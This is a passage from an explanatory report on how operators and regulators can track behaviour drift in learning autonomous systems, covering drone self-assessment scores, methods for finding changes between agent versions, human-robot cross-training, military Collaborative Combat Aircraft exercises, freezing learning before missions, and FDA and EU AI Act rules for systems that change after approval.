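In an invented example of 25 simulated flights, the drone visits four targets in 4 flights, three in 9, two in 8, one in 3 and none in 1. The operator wants at least three. U is then (4 × 2 + 9 × 1)/25 = 17/25, and L is (8 × 1 + 3 × 2 + 1 × 3)/25, which is also 17/25, so the score is 0, or "fair". If the operator wants four targets, the score drops to −0.81, or "very bad".

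In the study, a simulated fixed-wing drone had 60 seconds to pass within 25 metres of as many of six targets as it could, while saving battery and staying clear of the ground. It planned its flight with a neural network trained on 40,000 one-minute flights of random actions to predict the drone's next position. Conlon and colleagues ran 25 simulated missions in still air and 25 in a steady wind of about 7 metres per second. The table gives averages, with standard deviations in brackets, and the labels for four questions an operator might ask.

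| | Still air | Strong wind |
|---|---|---|
| Battery left | 52% (23) | 27% (23) |
| Time to first target | 17 s (4) | 16 s (8) |
| Targets visited | 3 (0) | 2.5 (1) |
| At least 40% battery left? | Very good | Very bad |
| First target within 20 seconds? | Very good | Very good |
| At least three targets? | Very good | Fair |
| At least four targets? | Very bad | Very bad |

The average numbers of targets visited are close, but the wind made the result much less certain, and the label for three targets reflects this. Given these answers, an operator could wait for calmer weather or settle for two targets.

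The labels can mislead because GOA is not a probability and depends on the choice of bins. If 20 of 25 simulated flights end with 42% battery and 5 end with 5%, a goal of at least 40% is met four times out of five. With bins one percentage point wide, as in the study, the score is −0.49, or "bad". With bins of ten points it is 0, or "fair", and with two bins, above and below the goal, it is 0.6, or "very good". Conlon and colleagues define "bad" as a high chance of failure, which is wrong here, though it is reasonable to give more weight to a drone that nearly runs out of power. Changing the bins could also make a drone appear to have drifted when it had not. A record should therefore give the share of successful simulations beside the label.

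The study compared the forecasts for the two winds with each other but not with later flights, and no operators took part. The drone had also finished learning. Conlon and colleagues cite earlier experiments in which such reports helped people decide which tasks to give simulated vehicles, but helping operators keep up with a drone that is still learning is a harder test.

On a laptop, each set of 25 simulations took an average of 46.7 seconds, and calculating the scores took about half a millisecond. That is acceptable before take-off. But if simulation time grows in proportion to mission length, a one-hour mission would need about 47 minutes, and a fixed-wing drone cannot stop in mid-air to wait for a new assessment. *Dynamic Competency Self-Assessment for Autonomous Agents* (2023) reduces the computing time by storing the program's predictions for each moment of the task and running a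 new assessment only when sensor readings differ from them by more than a set amount.

### Finding out what has changed

Release notes, the obvious source for a list of changes, can be incomplete. *Reliability of AI Agents* (2026) followed an agent in commercial use and found that its performance also changed outside the recorded releases.

Nayyar, Verma and Srivastava (2022), in *Differential Assessment of Black-Box AI Agents*, developed a method that finds changes in a system by testing it. Their example is a rover that could collect a rock sample with its battery only half full, but needs a full battery after an update. Mission planners who don't know this would send it out with too little charge and get too few samples.

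This kind of change is hard to find in a log, because a log records only what the rover did, not what it can no longer do. Nayyar and colleagues look for indirect signs. They start with a readable model of the old rover, which lists what each action requires and achieves, and use it to plan the same journeys the updated rover made. If the old model's plan has fewer steps, the rover has probably lost an ability. For example, it may now have to recharge before taking a sample. Their program then tests the suspect action in a simulator by having the rover try to collect a sample at half charge. The method works only if the rover always takes the shortest plan, since an extra step could otherwise be inefficiency.

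When half of the 402 possible entries in the rover's model differed from the old model, the new method needed an average of 61 simulator tests. An earlier method that learned the model from scratch needed 316 to reach the same accuracy. But the new method can miss changes in actions that its sample of recent behaviour does not cover, and each sample in the experiments contained only ten actions. The experiments also used simulated worlds with no chance events or hidden information. A drone in gusty wind would be much harder to assess, and somebody would first have to write the readable model.

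### Choosing which differences to show

An operator who reads that a drone "prefers sheltered routes" may still not recognise the new behaviour in flight. Amitai and Amir (2021), in *I Don't Think So*, created short videos of situations in which two agents act differently. Their program finds these situations in a simulator:

1. One agent, the leader, controls the simulation. At every step, the program also works out what the other agent would do.
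2. When the two choices differ, the program saves the situation and lets the other agent continue alone for a few steps.
3. It then returns to the saved situation and follows the leader until the next disagreement.
4. Later it swaps the roles, because the leader's choices determine which situations come up.

Unlike the trials on a second processor that the Defense Science Board described, this shows where each choice leads.

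There may be thousands of disagreements, so the program ranks them. Each agent has its own estimate of how good a situation is, which the program rescales to lie between 0 and 1. The value of a situation, V, is the sum of the two estimates, and the importance of a disagreement is

|V(where the leader ends up) − V(where the other agent ends up)|.

If the leader reaches a situation that the agents rate 0.9 and 0.7, and the other agent reaches one they rate 0.3 and 0.4, the importance is (0.9 + 0.7) − (0.3 + 0.4) = 0.9. If one car overtakes on the left and the other on the right, and both end up in the same place, the importance is 0. The program leaves out clips that overlap too much and shows the five highest-ranked disagreements that remain.

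The ranking is sensible for comparing skill but can hide differences that matter to an operator. If the old drone flew along a river and the new one flies over a school to reach the same checkpoint, the disagreement has an importance of 0 unless training taught the agents to avoid schools. Ranking disagreements by how often the situation occurs and how much the difference matters to the operator would suit a training history better.

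In their first study, Amitai and Amir had 74 people recruited online watch videos of pairs of agents playing Frogger, a game in which a frog crosses a busy road and a river, and choose the better player. The agents' average scores were 110,000, 55,000 and 50,000. One group saw the agents' disagreements, and the other saw a separate video of each agent's most important moments. The first group did significantly better on all three pairs. Some people in the second group thought the best agent was indecisive, apparently because one clip showed its frog hopping between logs. Two of the agents differed only in their amount of training, so comparing them is close to comparing an older version of a system with a newer one.

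In the second study, forty-five people watched simulated cars on a highway and judged which car gave more weight to a trait such as keeping its distance. Disagreement videos led to significantly better answers for one pair of cars, mostly because a separate video of one car happened to show it only in the bottom lane. Answers to another question were somewhat worse with disagreement videos, though possibly by chance. Those clips showed a car speeding along an empty lane, which made it look careless about distance. Participants had no clear preference between the two kinds of video.

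Five clips can therefore give a false impression of an agent. Neither study asked people to predict what an agent would do next, which operators have to do. The later *Contrastive Explanations for Comparing Preferences of Reinforcement Learning Agents* (2021) uses the same kind of disagreements to compare two agents' preferences. A statement of preference might cover situations that no clip shows, but it would also need to be tested by asking people to predict what the agent would do next.

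### Explaining before and after the mission

Operators are often busiest when they most need an explanation. In 2021 Miller argued for giving much of the explanation before and after the mission. During the mission, a system may act faster than a person can read, reading takes attention away from the task, and radio contact may fail. An operator can learn the system's purpose, plan and limits beforehand, and study the reasons for a strange decision afterwards. Preparation also shortens messages during the mission, because an operator who already knows that a drone will turn towards the river in strong wind needs no explanation when it does.

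*Multimodal, Adaptable, and Dynamic Human Autonomy Team Relationships* (Barber, Reinerman-Jones and colleagues, 2022) applies this argument to a system that recommends ways to stop small hostile drones. The system can sometimes act by itself, which confuses operators who do not know when it is allowed to. The design starts with training, then repeats a cycle of briefing, mission and review. The operator could see which actions the rules permit against a particular drone, which rule permits them, and how these permissions may change as the drone moves. The paper describes work in progress and has no results.

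Miller's argument is convincing for changes that happen between missions, which include most updates. It doesn't apply to changes during a mission, such as the loss of the X-15's rockets, which required an immediate warning. A briefing also works only if the operator remembers it hours later. If a system's new learning takes effect only after approval, the review is a natural time for the operator to object.

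### A sample record

The following invented record describes a patrol drone that changed its route after 40 flights. The record is for an operator who last used the drone after flight 22.

| Entry | Patrol drone 7 (invented example) |
|---|---|
| Version described | Saved after flight 40, on 14 May at 06:00. Learning is off until the mission ends. |
| Main change since flight 22 | In wind above 6 m/s, it flies to the east gate along the river. It used to follow the ridge. |
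| Evidence | The two saved versions chose different routes in 9 of 60 test cases, all with wind above 6 m/s. |
| Effects | It arrives about 3 minutes later and loses radio contact for up to 40 seconds below the dam. |
| Probable cause | Of the last 18 flights, 11 were in strong wind, when the ridge route used more battery. |
| Present competence | Finished the patrol with 25% battery left in 29 of 30 tests in light wind and 26 of 30 in strong wind. |
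| Not known | Fog: no flights or tests. Strong wind at night: not tested since flight 20. |
| Demonstration | Two 20-second clips of the same windy approach, one for each version. |

An operator could read this record in about a minute. Without it, the operator might see the drone turn towards the river, lose radio contact with it, and assume a fault. The record also lets the operator reject the change. The drone has saved battery by no longer watching the ridge in strong wind, and the people who run the patrol may decide that the saving isn't worth leaving the ridge unwatched.

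How often the drone surprises its operator depends on the conditions it flies in, so the rate could differ from the 15% of test cases (9 of 60) that produced disagreements. In a windy week, it could surprise the operator on nearly every trip to the gate. The record gives counts as well as conditions because 26 successes in 30 tests are compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 69% to 96%.

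Retesting everything after each change would soon become impractical. Three levels of wind, four kinds of weather, day and night, and five tasks make 120 combinations, or 3,600 tests at 30 per combination. Testers could start with today's task and the situations where the old and new versions behave differently, and mark older results as out of date until they have repeated those tests.

### When the assessment itself drifts

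A self-assessment can go wrong along with the system it describes. If a worn propeller makes a drone use 20% more power, but its simulator still models a new propeller, the drone will still report "very good" confidence in its battery. The same happens if the drone learns a new route and the simulator still contains the old one. A self-assessment would also have missed the false lesson in the harbour example if it relied on the same estimate that hostile boats were rare.

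Comparing a system's forecasts with its results can show whether the forecasts are reliable. *A Good Bot Always Knows Its Limitations*, a 2024 paper on the framework behind GOA, lists this comparison among the factors a system should assess. One common measure is the Brier score, the average squared difference between the forecast probability and the result, counted as 1 for success and 0 for failure. If a drone forecasts a 90% chance of success on each of 20 missions and succeeds in 18, its score is 0.09. If it succeeds in only 12, the score is 0.33. The worse score shows that the forecasts are unreliable but does not identify the cause, and the operator may get it only after eight missions have failed.

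Human assessment can drift too. In the deployment that *Reliability of AI Agents* examined, changes in who reviewed the agent's work hid a real improvement in its scores. Having the same reviewers periodically rescore a fixed set of old cases would help show whether the agent or the scoring had changed.

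## Rehearsing missions with people and machines together

An operator who has read that a patrol drone now follows the river in strong wind may still reach for the controls when it turns. The operator may have only a second or two to recognise the turn as normal and not intervene. People learn to do this through practice. Practice also brings up situations that nobody thought to include in the training history. Operators cause some of these themselves, for example by sending a second command before the drone has finished the first.

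A machine that learns can adapt during practice too. Adaptation by either partner can lower the surprise rate, but if both adapt at once, their expectations and actions may still not match. Suppose a robot hands over tools with its left arm and its human partner expects the right. If the person learns to expect the left while the robot learns to use the right, they are as badly matched as before.

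### Swapping roles with a robot

Human teams often practise by cross-training, in which members swap jobs to learn what their colleagues need from them. Nikolaidis and Shah (2013) adapted this in *Human-Robot Cross-Training* to a simple factory task, in which a person places screws in three positions and a robot drills each one. Some people like to place all the screws first, while others want each screw drilled before they place the next.

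The robot describes the task as a Markov decision process. This is a list of possible states, the actions available in each, the chance that an action leads to each next state, and a reward for each action. The chances represent what the robot expects the person to do, and the rewards determine what it does itself. Training alternates between two phases:

1. In the forward phase, the person places screws and the robot drills according to its current policy, its rule for choosing an action in each state. The robot counts the person's choices and updates its expectations.
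2. In the rotation phase, they swap. The person drills, and the robot places screws the way it expects the person would.
3. The robot adds a fixed reward to each action the person took while drilling, then calculates a new policy.

For example, the robot might start with one imaginary observation of each of three possible first placements. If the person then starts on the right in three rounds, the robot's estimate of that choice rises from 1/3 to 4/6. Suppose that with one screw in place, waiting has a reward of 2 and drilling at once has a reward of 0, so the robot waits. When the person takes the robot's role and drills at once, the robot adds 5 to the reward for that action. Unless later rewards change the balance, it will drill at once next time. Its policy changes only between rounds, so the person sees consistent behaviour within each round.

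Nikolaidis and Shah recruited 36 people at MIT, asked how they wanted to do the task, and started the robot with a policy that clearly differed from their preference. One group swapped roles with the robot in a virtual workshop. The other group kept its role of placing screws and marked each robot action as good, neutral or bad, and a standard reinforcement-learning algorithm used these marks as rewards. Everyone then did the task with a real industrial robot called Abbie, which followed the policy learned in training.

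| Average result | Swapped roles | Gave marks |
|---|---|---|
| Drilling actions that matched the person's preference | 96% | 75% |
| Person and robot moving at the same time | 5.4 s | 3.2 s |
| Person waiting for the robot | 7.2 s | 10.2 s |
| Robot waiting for the person | 4.6 s | 9.2 s |
| "I trusted Abbie to do the right thing at the right time" (1 to 5) | 3.8 | 2.8 |

All these differences were statistically significant. The times cover only the 20 participants who wanted to place the next screw while Abbie drilled the last one, because a person's method affects waiting times. Nikolaidis and Shah report that people waited 41% less after swapping roles, but their averages show that these people waited 29% less and the other group waited 41% longer. Some people in the group that gave marks waited because they weren't sure what Abbie would do next, and some stood back while it moved.

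It is less clear whether swapping roles made the difference. Someone who takes the robot's place in a drill shows it the right action, whereas a bad mark only shows that one action was wrong. The two groups also used different learning algorithms, and there was no comparison group without practice. But some people adapted too, since eight of the 36 participants changed their preferred method during training.

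The experiment also suggests a way for a machine to detect that its operator's preference has changed. Nikolaidis and Shah measured the robot's uncertainty about the person by entropy, which is highest when every choice is assigned the same probability. If the robot assigns equal probability to three placements, the entropy is 1.58 bits. If it assigns 80% to one and 10% to each of the others, the entropy is 0.92 bits. After cross-training, the entropy differed significantly between people who had kept their preference and people who had switched. In a later article on the method, *Improved human–robot team performance through cross-training* (2015), Nikolaidis, Lasota and colleagues discuss using this kind of measure to detect human errors.

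The task had only 27 states, and cross-training becomes tedious when there are many more. According to *Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), this is because the robot needs many training rounds to learn a separate model of each person. Swapping roles is also harder when the jobs differ widely, since an analyst who works with a surveillance drone, for example, would have to learn to fly it.

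### Practising with variations

A team can repeat one procedure until everyone knows it, but *Pluggable Social Artificial Intelligence for Enabling Human-Agent Teaming* (2019) warns that procedures often fail when the real task differs from the practised one. In perturbation training, members instead practise slightly different versions of the task while keeping their own jobs. Gorman, Cooke and Amazeen (2010) studied this method with human teams in *Training Adaptive Teams*.

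Ramakrishnan, Zhang and Shah (2017), in *Perturbation Training for Human-Robot Teams*, extended perturbation training, in which teams practise variations of a task, to pairs in which both partners learn. Their program stores what it learned from each variation and uses the most relevant experience for a new one. They tested 36 pairs in a simulation. On the new tasks that differed most from the last one practised, pairs that had practised variations scored significantly higher than pairs that had repeated one procedure.

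The researchers varied the task, but a learning system can also change its behaviour in a familiar task. A rehearsal could prepare operators for this by including a few runs with an older version of the machine or one with a deliberate fault.

### A document, a practice round or neither

None of this shows whether practice works better than reading. Bowers, Agbeyibor and colleagues (2025), in *Model Cards for AI Teammates*, compared the two in a surveillance game. They recruited 60 people from a university, nearly all of them regular video-game players at some time, and divided them into three groups of 20:

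- The document group read six pages on how the AI teammate planned its route and made decisions, and on its strengths and weaknesses.
- The practice group flew a training round with the teammate.
- The control group learned only that the teammate would help with the search and how to give it commands.

The document and control groups also flew a training round, but without the teammate. Everyone then played four scored rounds of four minutes each.

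The player flew one aircraft and the AI teammate flew another. They could safely identify a target as hostile or neutral from a distance, but to identify a hostile target's weapon, one of them had to fly within the weapon's range and risk damage. The teammate's aircraft was tougher, so it made sense to send the teammate to identify weapons. Players could let the teammate set its own priorities in Auto mode, set the priorities themselves, or override it with direct commands such as a point to fly to.

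A team earned 10 points for each target it identified and 5 for each weapon, plus 70 for each health point and 15 for each second it had left. It lost 400 points if the player's aircraft was destroyed and 300 if the teammate's was. Bowers and colleagues tested four hypotheses about the two groups, one of which had prepared with a document and the other with practice.

| Hypothesis: compared with the control group, prepared players will | Result |
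|---|---|
| Score higher | Not supported. Averages were 1,287 with the document, 1,295 with practice and 1,275 with neither |
| Send the teammate to identify weapons more often | Supported, with the clearest differences in the first two rounds |
| Understand the teammate better | Not established. Quiz scores out of 3 were 1.85, 1.84 and 1.50, a difference that could be chance |
| Have a lower workload | Not supported. The practice group reported more effort and frustration than the others |

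The similar scores are not very surprising, because the control group had also practised with the teammate by the end of its first scored round. By the later rounds, its players had begun to send the teammate to the weapons too. Preparation mainly helped people find this strategy sooner.

The document group relied on the teammate most. Many of its members left all the weapons to the teammate and kept their own aircraft safe, which earned about 1,300 points, 600 for the targets and 700 for full health. To score much more, a team had to identify everything before time ran out. The teammate couldn't identify all the weapons alone in time, so the player had to take some risk. Each lost health point cancelled out 4.7 seconds of the time bonus, and many players who tried this lost more than they gained. The best finish, 84 seconds early, earned a bonus of 1,260.

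Bowers and colleagues regard the document group's caution as a drawback because it prevented high scores, but for some missions an air force might well prefer a crew that does fairly well every time. A score of 1,300 is slightly above the average of every group, and the document group did best in the final round. Its scores also varied less, with a standard deviation of 140 against 253 for the practice group, though this difference could be chance.

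The practice group experimented more, using Auto mode more than the other groups did, especially in the first two rounds. Eight of its members found the mode effective, compared with two of the other 40 participants. Six people in the other groups said they hesitated to use it because they did not understand it and would not risk trying it in a scored round. But the practice group described the teammate mostly by what it did, and had a weaker grasp of why it did it.

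The quiz comes closest to measuring the surprise rate, because it asked what the teammate would do in three situations.

| Question | Document | Practice | Control |
|---|---|---|---|
| Will it go to a single nearby target or a distant cluster? | 60% right | 47% | 45% |
| Will it detour to nearby targets on its way to a commanded area? | 80% | 89% | 75% |
| Will it favour a quarter of the map with six more targets than the others? | 45% | 47% | 30% |

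The first question had two possible answers, so the practice and control groups' scores were no better than chance. The practice group did best on detours, which are easy to watch. The third question depended on a rule requiring a lead of seven targets, so six was not enough, and hardly anyone could have worked that out from a few minutes of flying. Even the document group, which had read about how the teammate made decisions, got 38% of its answers wrong overall. Three questions are too few to measure anyone's understanding precisely, but the results show that people can use a system quite well and still often mispredict what it will do.

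In interviews, 23 participants valued knowing how the teammate made decisions, and 13 valued knowing its strengths and weaknesses. Most found the formulas too complicated to use during play, and eight readers needed a round or two before they could apply what they had read. Bowers and colleagues recommend combining a document with structured practice and free experimentation. The advice is sensible, but no group received the combination, so the study does not show that it works better than its parts alone.

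Some participants without AI experience assumed that all machine-learning systems keep learning in use. The teammate followed fixed rules throughout, so an operator with this belief could mistake a rule they had not yet seen applied for something the machine had just learned. A briefing should therefore state whether the system learns in use.

### Changing the teammate between rounds

The teammate never changed, so Bowers and colleagues' results show how people get to know a stable system, not how they cope with behaviour drift. A longer version of the game could test that by having players fly eight rounds and changing the teammate after the fourth. For instance, the teammate could start to favour a quarter of the map once that quarter has a lead of three targets instead of seven, so it would leave its current area more often.

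| Group | Before round 5 | What the group would show |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | No change | How much players improve anyway |
| 2 | Change, no warning | The harm done by an unannounced change |
| 3 | Change, with a one-paragraph note | Whether reading is enough |
| 4 | Change, with a practice round | Whether practice is enough |
| 5 | Change, with both | Whether the combination does better |
| 6 | New players, who meet only the changed version | Whether experience of the old version does harm |

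The comparison between groups 2 and 6 matters most for mission rehearsal. If the new players predicted the changed teammate better than players with four rounds of experience, the earlier practice would have made predictions worse. Bansal and colleagues' game suggests this could happen, since its players lost money by relying on what they had learned about the old version.

Bowers and colleagues paused each round three times to ask players about the situation. The new experiment could use those pauses to ask players to predict what the teammate will do next. With 20 people in a group, that gives 60 predictions per round, and a rise from 12 wrong predictions to 24 would be fairly easy to detect. The researchers should count situations affected by the change separately from the rest. They could also add a group whose teammate changes by one target per round, to imitate learning in service.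 Players might find this gradual change harder to notice.

### Military practice in late 2026

The National Academies' *Human-AI Teaming* (2022), a report for the US Air Force, concluded that training people and AI systems as a unit would become more important. It recommended simulated practice with disturbances, rare cases and new events, and suggested using the quieter periods before and after missions. It also called for considerable research on how to do this. For software drift, it advised testing over a system's lifetime, but drift also creates a need for new training.

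Norwegian defence researchers Stensrud, Simonsen and colleagues (2024) proposed training for drone swarm operators in *Situation Awareness Training as a Prerequisite for Handling Complexity in Human-Autonomy Teaming*. Operators would first learn what the drones can do in stable conditions, then how that changes with conditions, and finally plan and fly simulated missions. The researchers recommended a fresh analysis of the swarm's tasks and conditions for each new version. They have proposed experiments on this training but reported no results.

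DARPA's Air Combat Evolution programme shows how fast the machine in such a team can change. Its machine-learning software flew a modified F-16 called the X-62A. DefenseScoop (2024) reports 21 test flights between December 2022 and September 2023, with changes to more than 100,000 lines of flight-critical software. According to FLYING's *DARPA Achieves Major Breakthrough with AI-Controlled Aircraft*, engineers retrained the AI daily, updated the flight-control software overnight and flew it the next morning. In the first dogfight against a human-piloted F-16, the two aircraft came within 2,000 feet of each other.

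The X-62A's software was retrained periodically on a very short cycle, and two pilots stayed in the cockpit for safety. The number of changed lines does not measure how much the software's behaviour changed, because one changed line can matter more than a thousand others. But a pilot who practised with the software one day could not assume it would fly the same way the next.

The US Air Force plans to fly uncrewed aircraft, called Collaborative Combat Aircraft, alongside its fighters. In 2024 it set up an Experimental Operations Unit to write a "playbook" of tactics for them, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Air Force’s Experimental Ops Unit Flies and Maintains Anduril CCA*. The U.S. Air Force's *Experimental Operations Unit accelerates Collaborative Combat Aircraft program* reports that members of the unit controlled every flight themselves, without engineers or test pilots, in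 a California exercise with the YFQ-44A, one of the two prototypes. The unit then flew the aircraft at Creech Air Force Base in Nevada, with crewed aircraft and outside the usual test environment, according to MeriTalk's *Air Force Tests Collaborative Combat Aircraft in Operational Exercise*.

This brings operators and machines together while the operators' experience can still influence the design, but it also means that they practise with an unfinished system. According to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Coming Soon*, the YFQ-44A had flown with two autonomy programs by February 2026. A pilot's experience of the aircraft with one program may be a poor guide to how it flies with the other.

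By September, the YFQ-44A had flown alongside F-35 fighters, but its maker was still working towards a true demonstration of teaming (Newdick, 2026, *Anduril’s YFQ-44A Fury CCA Has Flown Alongside F-35s*). In November, Collaborative Combat Aircraft flew in formation and performed long-range air-combat manoeuvres for the first time (Stassis, 2026, *First-ever Collaborative Combat Aircraft fly in formation, demonstrate air combat maneuvers*).

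On 3 December, four of the drones had just flown from Nevada to Florida for Emerald Flag, their first large exercise with crewed fighters. The unit's director of operations expected the exercise to build "intangibles like trust", which he considered as valuable as checking that the radio works. Trevithick and Altman (2026), in *USAF ‘Fighter Drones’ Fly Cross-Country To Their First Large Scale Exercise*, also report that the Air Force has ordered both designs into production and wants at least 500 such aircraft by 2032. Much of the joint practice will therefore happen while the Air Force is already buying the aircraft.

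### Judging a surprise

Major Greg Search, the first Air Force pilot to operate one of these aircraft, argues in *A Rulebook for Surprises* (War on the Rocks, 2026) that crews also need a different attitude to surprise. Pilots usually treat unexpected behaviour as a malfunction, he writes, but an autonomous aircraft may do something "both correct and unexpected". If crews stop it every time it surprises them, they lose the benefit of a machine that can find solutions they had not thought of.

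He proposes an "agent manual" that would cover all aircraft using the same control software. It would have three main features:

- It would classify tasks by how hard they are for the software. A program trained to patrol a rectangular area might adapt more easily to a new mission in a rectangle than to its old mission in an area of another shape.
- It would estimate the probability of each behaviour, using simulators to map where the software is reliable.
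- It would rate a task as riskier when the operator has little time to give commands, for example during a high-speed interception.

The Air Force's Air Combat Command has drafted three volumes of operating manuals for the aircraft. Search reviewed them and found no guidance that teaches operators to judge whether a machine's surprising behaviour is clever or a failure. He writes in a personal capacity, and his own manual is still a proposal.

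His own experience shows how hard the judgement can be. On the first live flight with the control software, the aircraft only had to hold its altitude and speed and stay inside an area on the map. It made an inappropriate turn, and he sent it onto a preplanned heading to reduce the risk of a collision. Experts were on call during the test, but a pilot in combat would have to decide alone.

Rehearsal could train this judgement. Suppose an instructor shows a crew recordings of 20 surprises, made up of 15 good solutions and 5 faults. If the crew stops them all, it loses the 15 good solutions, but allowing them all lets the 5 faults through. Instructors should score both kinds of mistake and count a missed fault more heavily if it could cause a collision. In flight, a crew that cannot tell in time whether a surprise is a fault should stop the manoeuvre and study it afterwards.

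Crews taught to expect surprises may ignore the first signs of behaviour drift, so they should report the surprises they accept as well as those they stop. If a new version starts cutting across one corner of its patrol area, ten reports from different crews would reveal a pattern that each crew alone might dismiss. Updates also limit how long Search's probabilities stay valid because, as he points out, a bug in the latest software can cause an error however good the training data were.

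### How soon a rehearsal goes stale

If a machine keeps changing, what its operator learned in rehearsal gradually becomes wrong. Suppose each change alters the machine's behaviour in a share d of the situations the operator has practised, and that the changes fall at random and never reverse. After k changes, the share of those situations in which the operator still knows what to expect is

(1 − d)ᵏ.

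If d is 2%, this share is about 94% after three changes, 90% after five and 50% after 34. An operator who will accept being wrong in at most 5% of practised situations would therefore need a new rehearsal after the third change, which comes after three months if the system is updated monthly, or three days with overnight retraining of the kind DARPA used.

Real changes are less regular. The simulated service agent that learned to grant refunds was stable for 60 rounds and then changed abruptly, so a rehearsal after round 50 would still have seemed recent when the change came. Scheduling practice by how much the machine has changed is safer. Engineers can save the version used in rehearsal, run it and the current version on the same 200 cases, and call the operator back when, say, 10 results differ. Those 10 cases are also the best to practise first. Comparing each version only with the one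 before would miss changes that build up slowly.

### Freezing the system until the mission is over

The simplest way to keep a rehearsal valid is to turn learning off between the rehearsal and the end of the mission. The cross-training experiment did this. When the real task began, Abbie used a policy it had already learned.

A frozen machine can't adapt if conditions change after the rehearsal. Suppose new enemy jamming makes it fail in a situations that it used to handle. A machine that kept learning would correct a share r of these failures but might also introduce e new errors in situations where the operator trusts it. If the operator catches none of the failures, the frozen machine makes a errors and the learning one makes (1 − r)a + e. Learning is better only when

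r × a > e.

With 10 new failures, a learning machine that corrects 60% of them and adds 4 new errors ends up with 8 errors, while a frozen machine makes 10. With only 2 new failures, the learning machine makes about 5 errors and the frozen one makes 2. Freezing is therefore usually better for a short mission soon after rehearsal. Over several months, conditions may change enough to make learning worthwhile, but the operator will then need to practise again during the deployment.

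A unit can get some of both benefits by letting only a copy of the system learn, as with the Defense Science Board's second processor, and having operators rehearse with that copy before it replaces the old version. The machine still cannot respond to something new during the current mission, so a person must be able to take over.

What needs freezing depends on the system. An agent's stored notes and tools need freezing as well as its weights. Freezing a controller like the X-15's MH-96 would remove the rapid adjustment it was built to provide. The pilot could instead rehearse with the adjustment working normally and then with it failing.

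The hardest decision is whether to correct a fault found in the final rehearsal. Engineers may be able to fix it overnight, but the crew would then fly with a version it has never practised with. If the fault occurs only in a situation the crew can recognise and avoid, keeping the old version may be safer. Otherwise, engineers should install the correction, and the crew should repeat at least the affected parts of the mission in a simulator before leaving.

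## Rules for systems that change after approval

Regulators usually approve a system based on tests of one version, but a system that learns in service may soon behave differently from the version that passed. Regulators cannot easily repeat the approval every time the system changes.

Suppose a company sells a program that reads a stream of measurements and decides which cases need action first. In a hospital emergency department, it ranks patients by urgency for a triage nurse. At a military base, it picks out hostile drones and aims a gun at them, while an operator watches and can stop it. In both places, it retrains every night on the day's cases, and the new version replaces the old one at six in the morning.

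### A year of retesting

A regulator might want evidence that the program fails in fewer than 1% of cases. By the same arithmetic as for surprises in a rehearsal, 95% confidence requires 299 independent test runs without a failure. If every nightly change voids the evidence, a year of testing requires 299 × 365 = 109,135 runs.

The test would also reject many good versions. A version that fails in only 0.1% of cases, a tenth of the permitted rate, has about a 74% chance of completing 299 runs without a failure, so the company would hold back roughly one in four such updates. Testers could allow one failure, but they would then need 473 runs for the same confidence.

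If all 365 of the year's versions were bad, each failing in exactly 1% of cases, about 18 would pass by luck. To keep the chance of passing even one bad version that year below 5%, testers would need 886 clean runs a night, or 323,390 a year. Simulation can supply that many runs, but they count only if the simulated cases resemble real ones and differ enough from each other to be independent.

### US medical devices

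The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA) reviews medical devices before sale, and a company may have to apply again before it makes a significant change. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) sets out a way to get approval for future changes in advance. The company submits a plan in three parts, which for the triage program might look like this:

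- **Planned changes.** The program will retrain on the hospital's own patients, using the same measurements for the same purpose.
- **Methods for developing, testing and installing them.** Each new version must find at least 95% of the urgent patients in 1,000 stored cases that it has not trained on. Otherwise the old version stays in use.
- **Impact assessment.** Retraining may suit local patients better but make the program worse at recognising rare illnesses, so the company will test those separately.

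Once the FDA has authorised the plan, the company can make the changes it describes without applying each time. *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices* (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025) notes that other changes may still need a new application. An example might be an update that lets a program approved for adults rank children as well. The FDA first finalised the guidance in December 2024 (King & Spalding, *FDA Publishes Final Predetermined Change Control Plan Guidance*, 2024) and issued the current version in August 2025.

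In a 2019 discussion paper, the FDA wrote that the AI devices it had cleared or approved by then were typically "locked", meaning frozen before sale. Companies can use a change control plan to ask for more freedom, but the existence of such plans does not show that the FDA has cleared any device that learns continuously in service.

The plan depends on how reliably its tests reject inadequate versions. If 100 of the 1,000 stored cases are urgent, a version that would find only 93% of all urgent patients still has about a 29% chance of finding at least 95 of those 100 and passing. With nightly retraining, a slightly different version is tested the next day and may pass even if the previous one failed.

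### The EU AI Act

The EU AI Act sets its strictest requirements for uses it classes as high-risk, which include emergency patient triage. Before release, the provider (the company that puts the system on the market) must assess whether the system meets the Act's requirements. A substantial modification requires a new assessment. Article 3(23) defines such a modification as a change after release that the provider did not foresee or plan in the first assessment, and that affects compliance or alters the system's intended purpose.

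For systems that continue to learn, the Act makes an exception for changes the provider determined in advance and recorded in its technical documentation. This resembles the FDA's plan, except that the FDA reviews the plan, whereas providers of many high-risk systems carry out their own assessment. How much the exception allows depends largely on how specific the provider has to be. "The program will learn from new patients" would cover almost any change, while "The program will adjust how it weighs blood pressure, and will still find 95% of urgent patients" would at least give an inspector something to check.

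Providers of systems that keep learning must also control feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence the data the system learns from later. Suppose 8 in 100 patients with back pain have a serious illness. Staff find all eight when the program marks these patients as urgent, but only four when it does not. Once the program stops marking them, the rate in its records falls to 4%, and each night's training seems to confirm that back pain is low risk. The hospital could break the loop by fully examining a random sample of the patients the program ranks low.

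These rules are harder to apply to agents. Nannini and colleagues count an agent's growing memory as part of the "adaptiveness" in the Act's definition of an AI system, but the line between adaptation the provider anticipated and a substantial modification remains unclear. They report that, as of early 2026, the EU's AI Office had published no guidance specifically on agents or on behaviour that changes while a system runs. They conclude that untraceable drift is incompatible with the rules for high-risk systems, which makes sense because a provider that cannot tell what changed cannot show that it had planned the change.

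Many agents are not high-risk, though. In Nannini and colleagues' classification, the AI Act mainly requires transparency from a customer-service agent, unless the agent takes part in decisions about matters such as credit or insurance. The rule on substantial modification would therefore do little to help a shop whose agent had learned to grant refunds too freely.

The high-risk duties do not apply yet. An amending law, the Digital Omnibus, entered into force on 27 July 2026 and moved them to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). The earlier date covers uses listed in the Act, such as triage, and the later one covers AI in products that fall under existing EU safety law, such as lifts. High-risk systems on the market by the date that applies to them generally come under the rules only if their design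 changes significantly afterwards. A company already selling a system that learns nightly would therefore have a reason to argue that its changes are minor.

### US weapons

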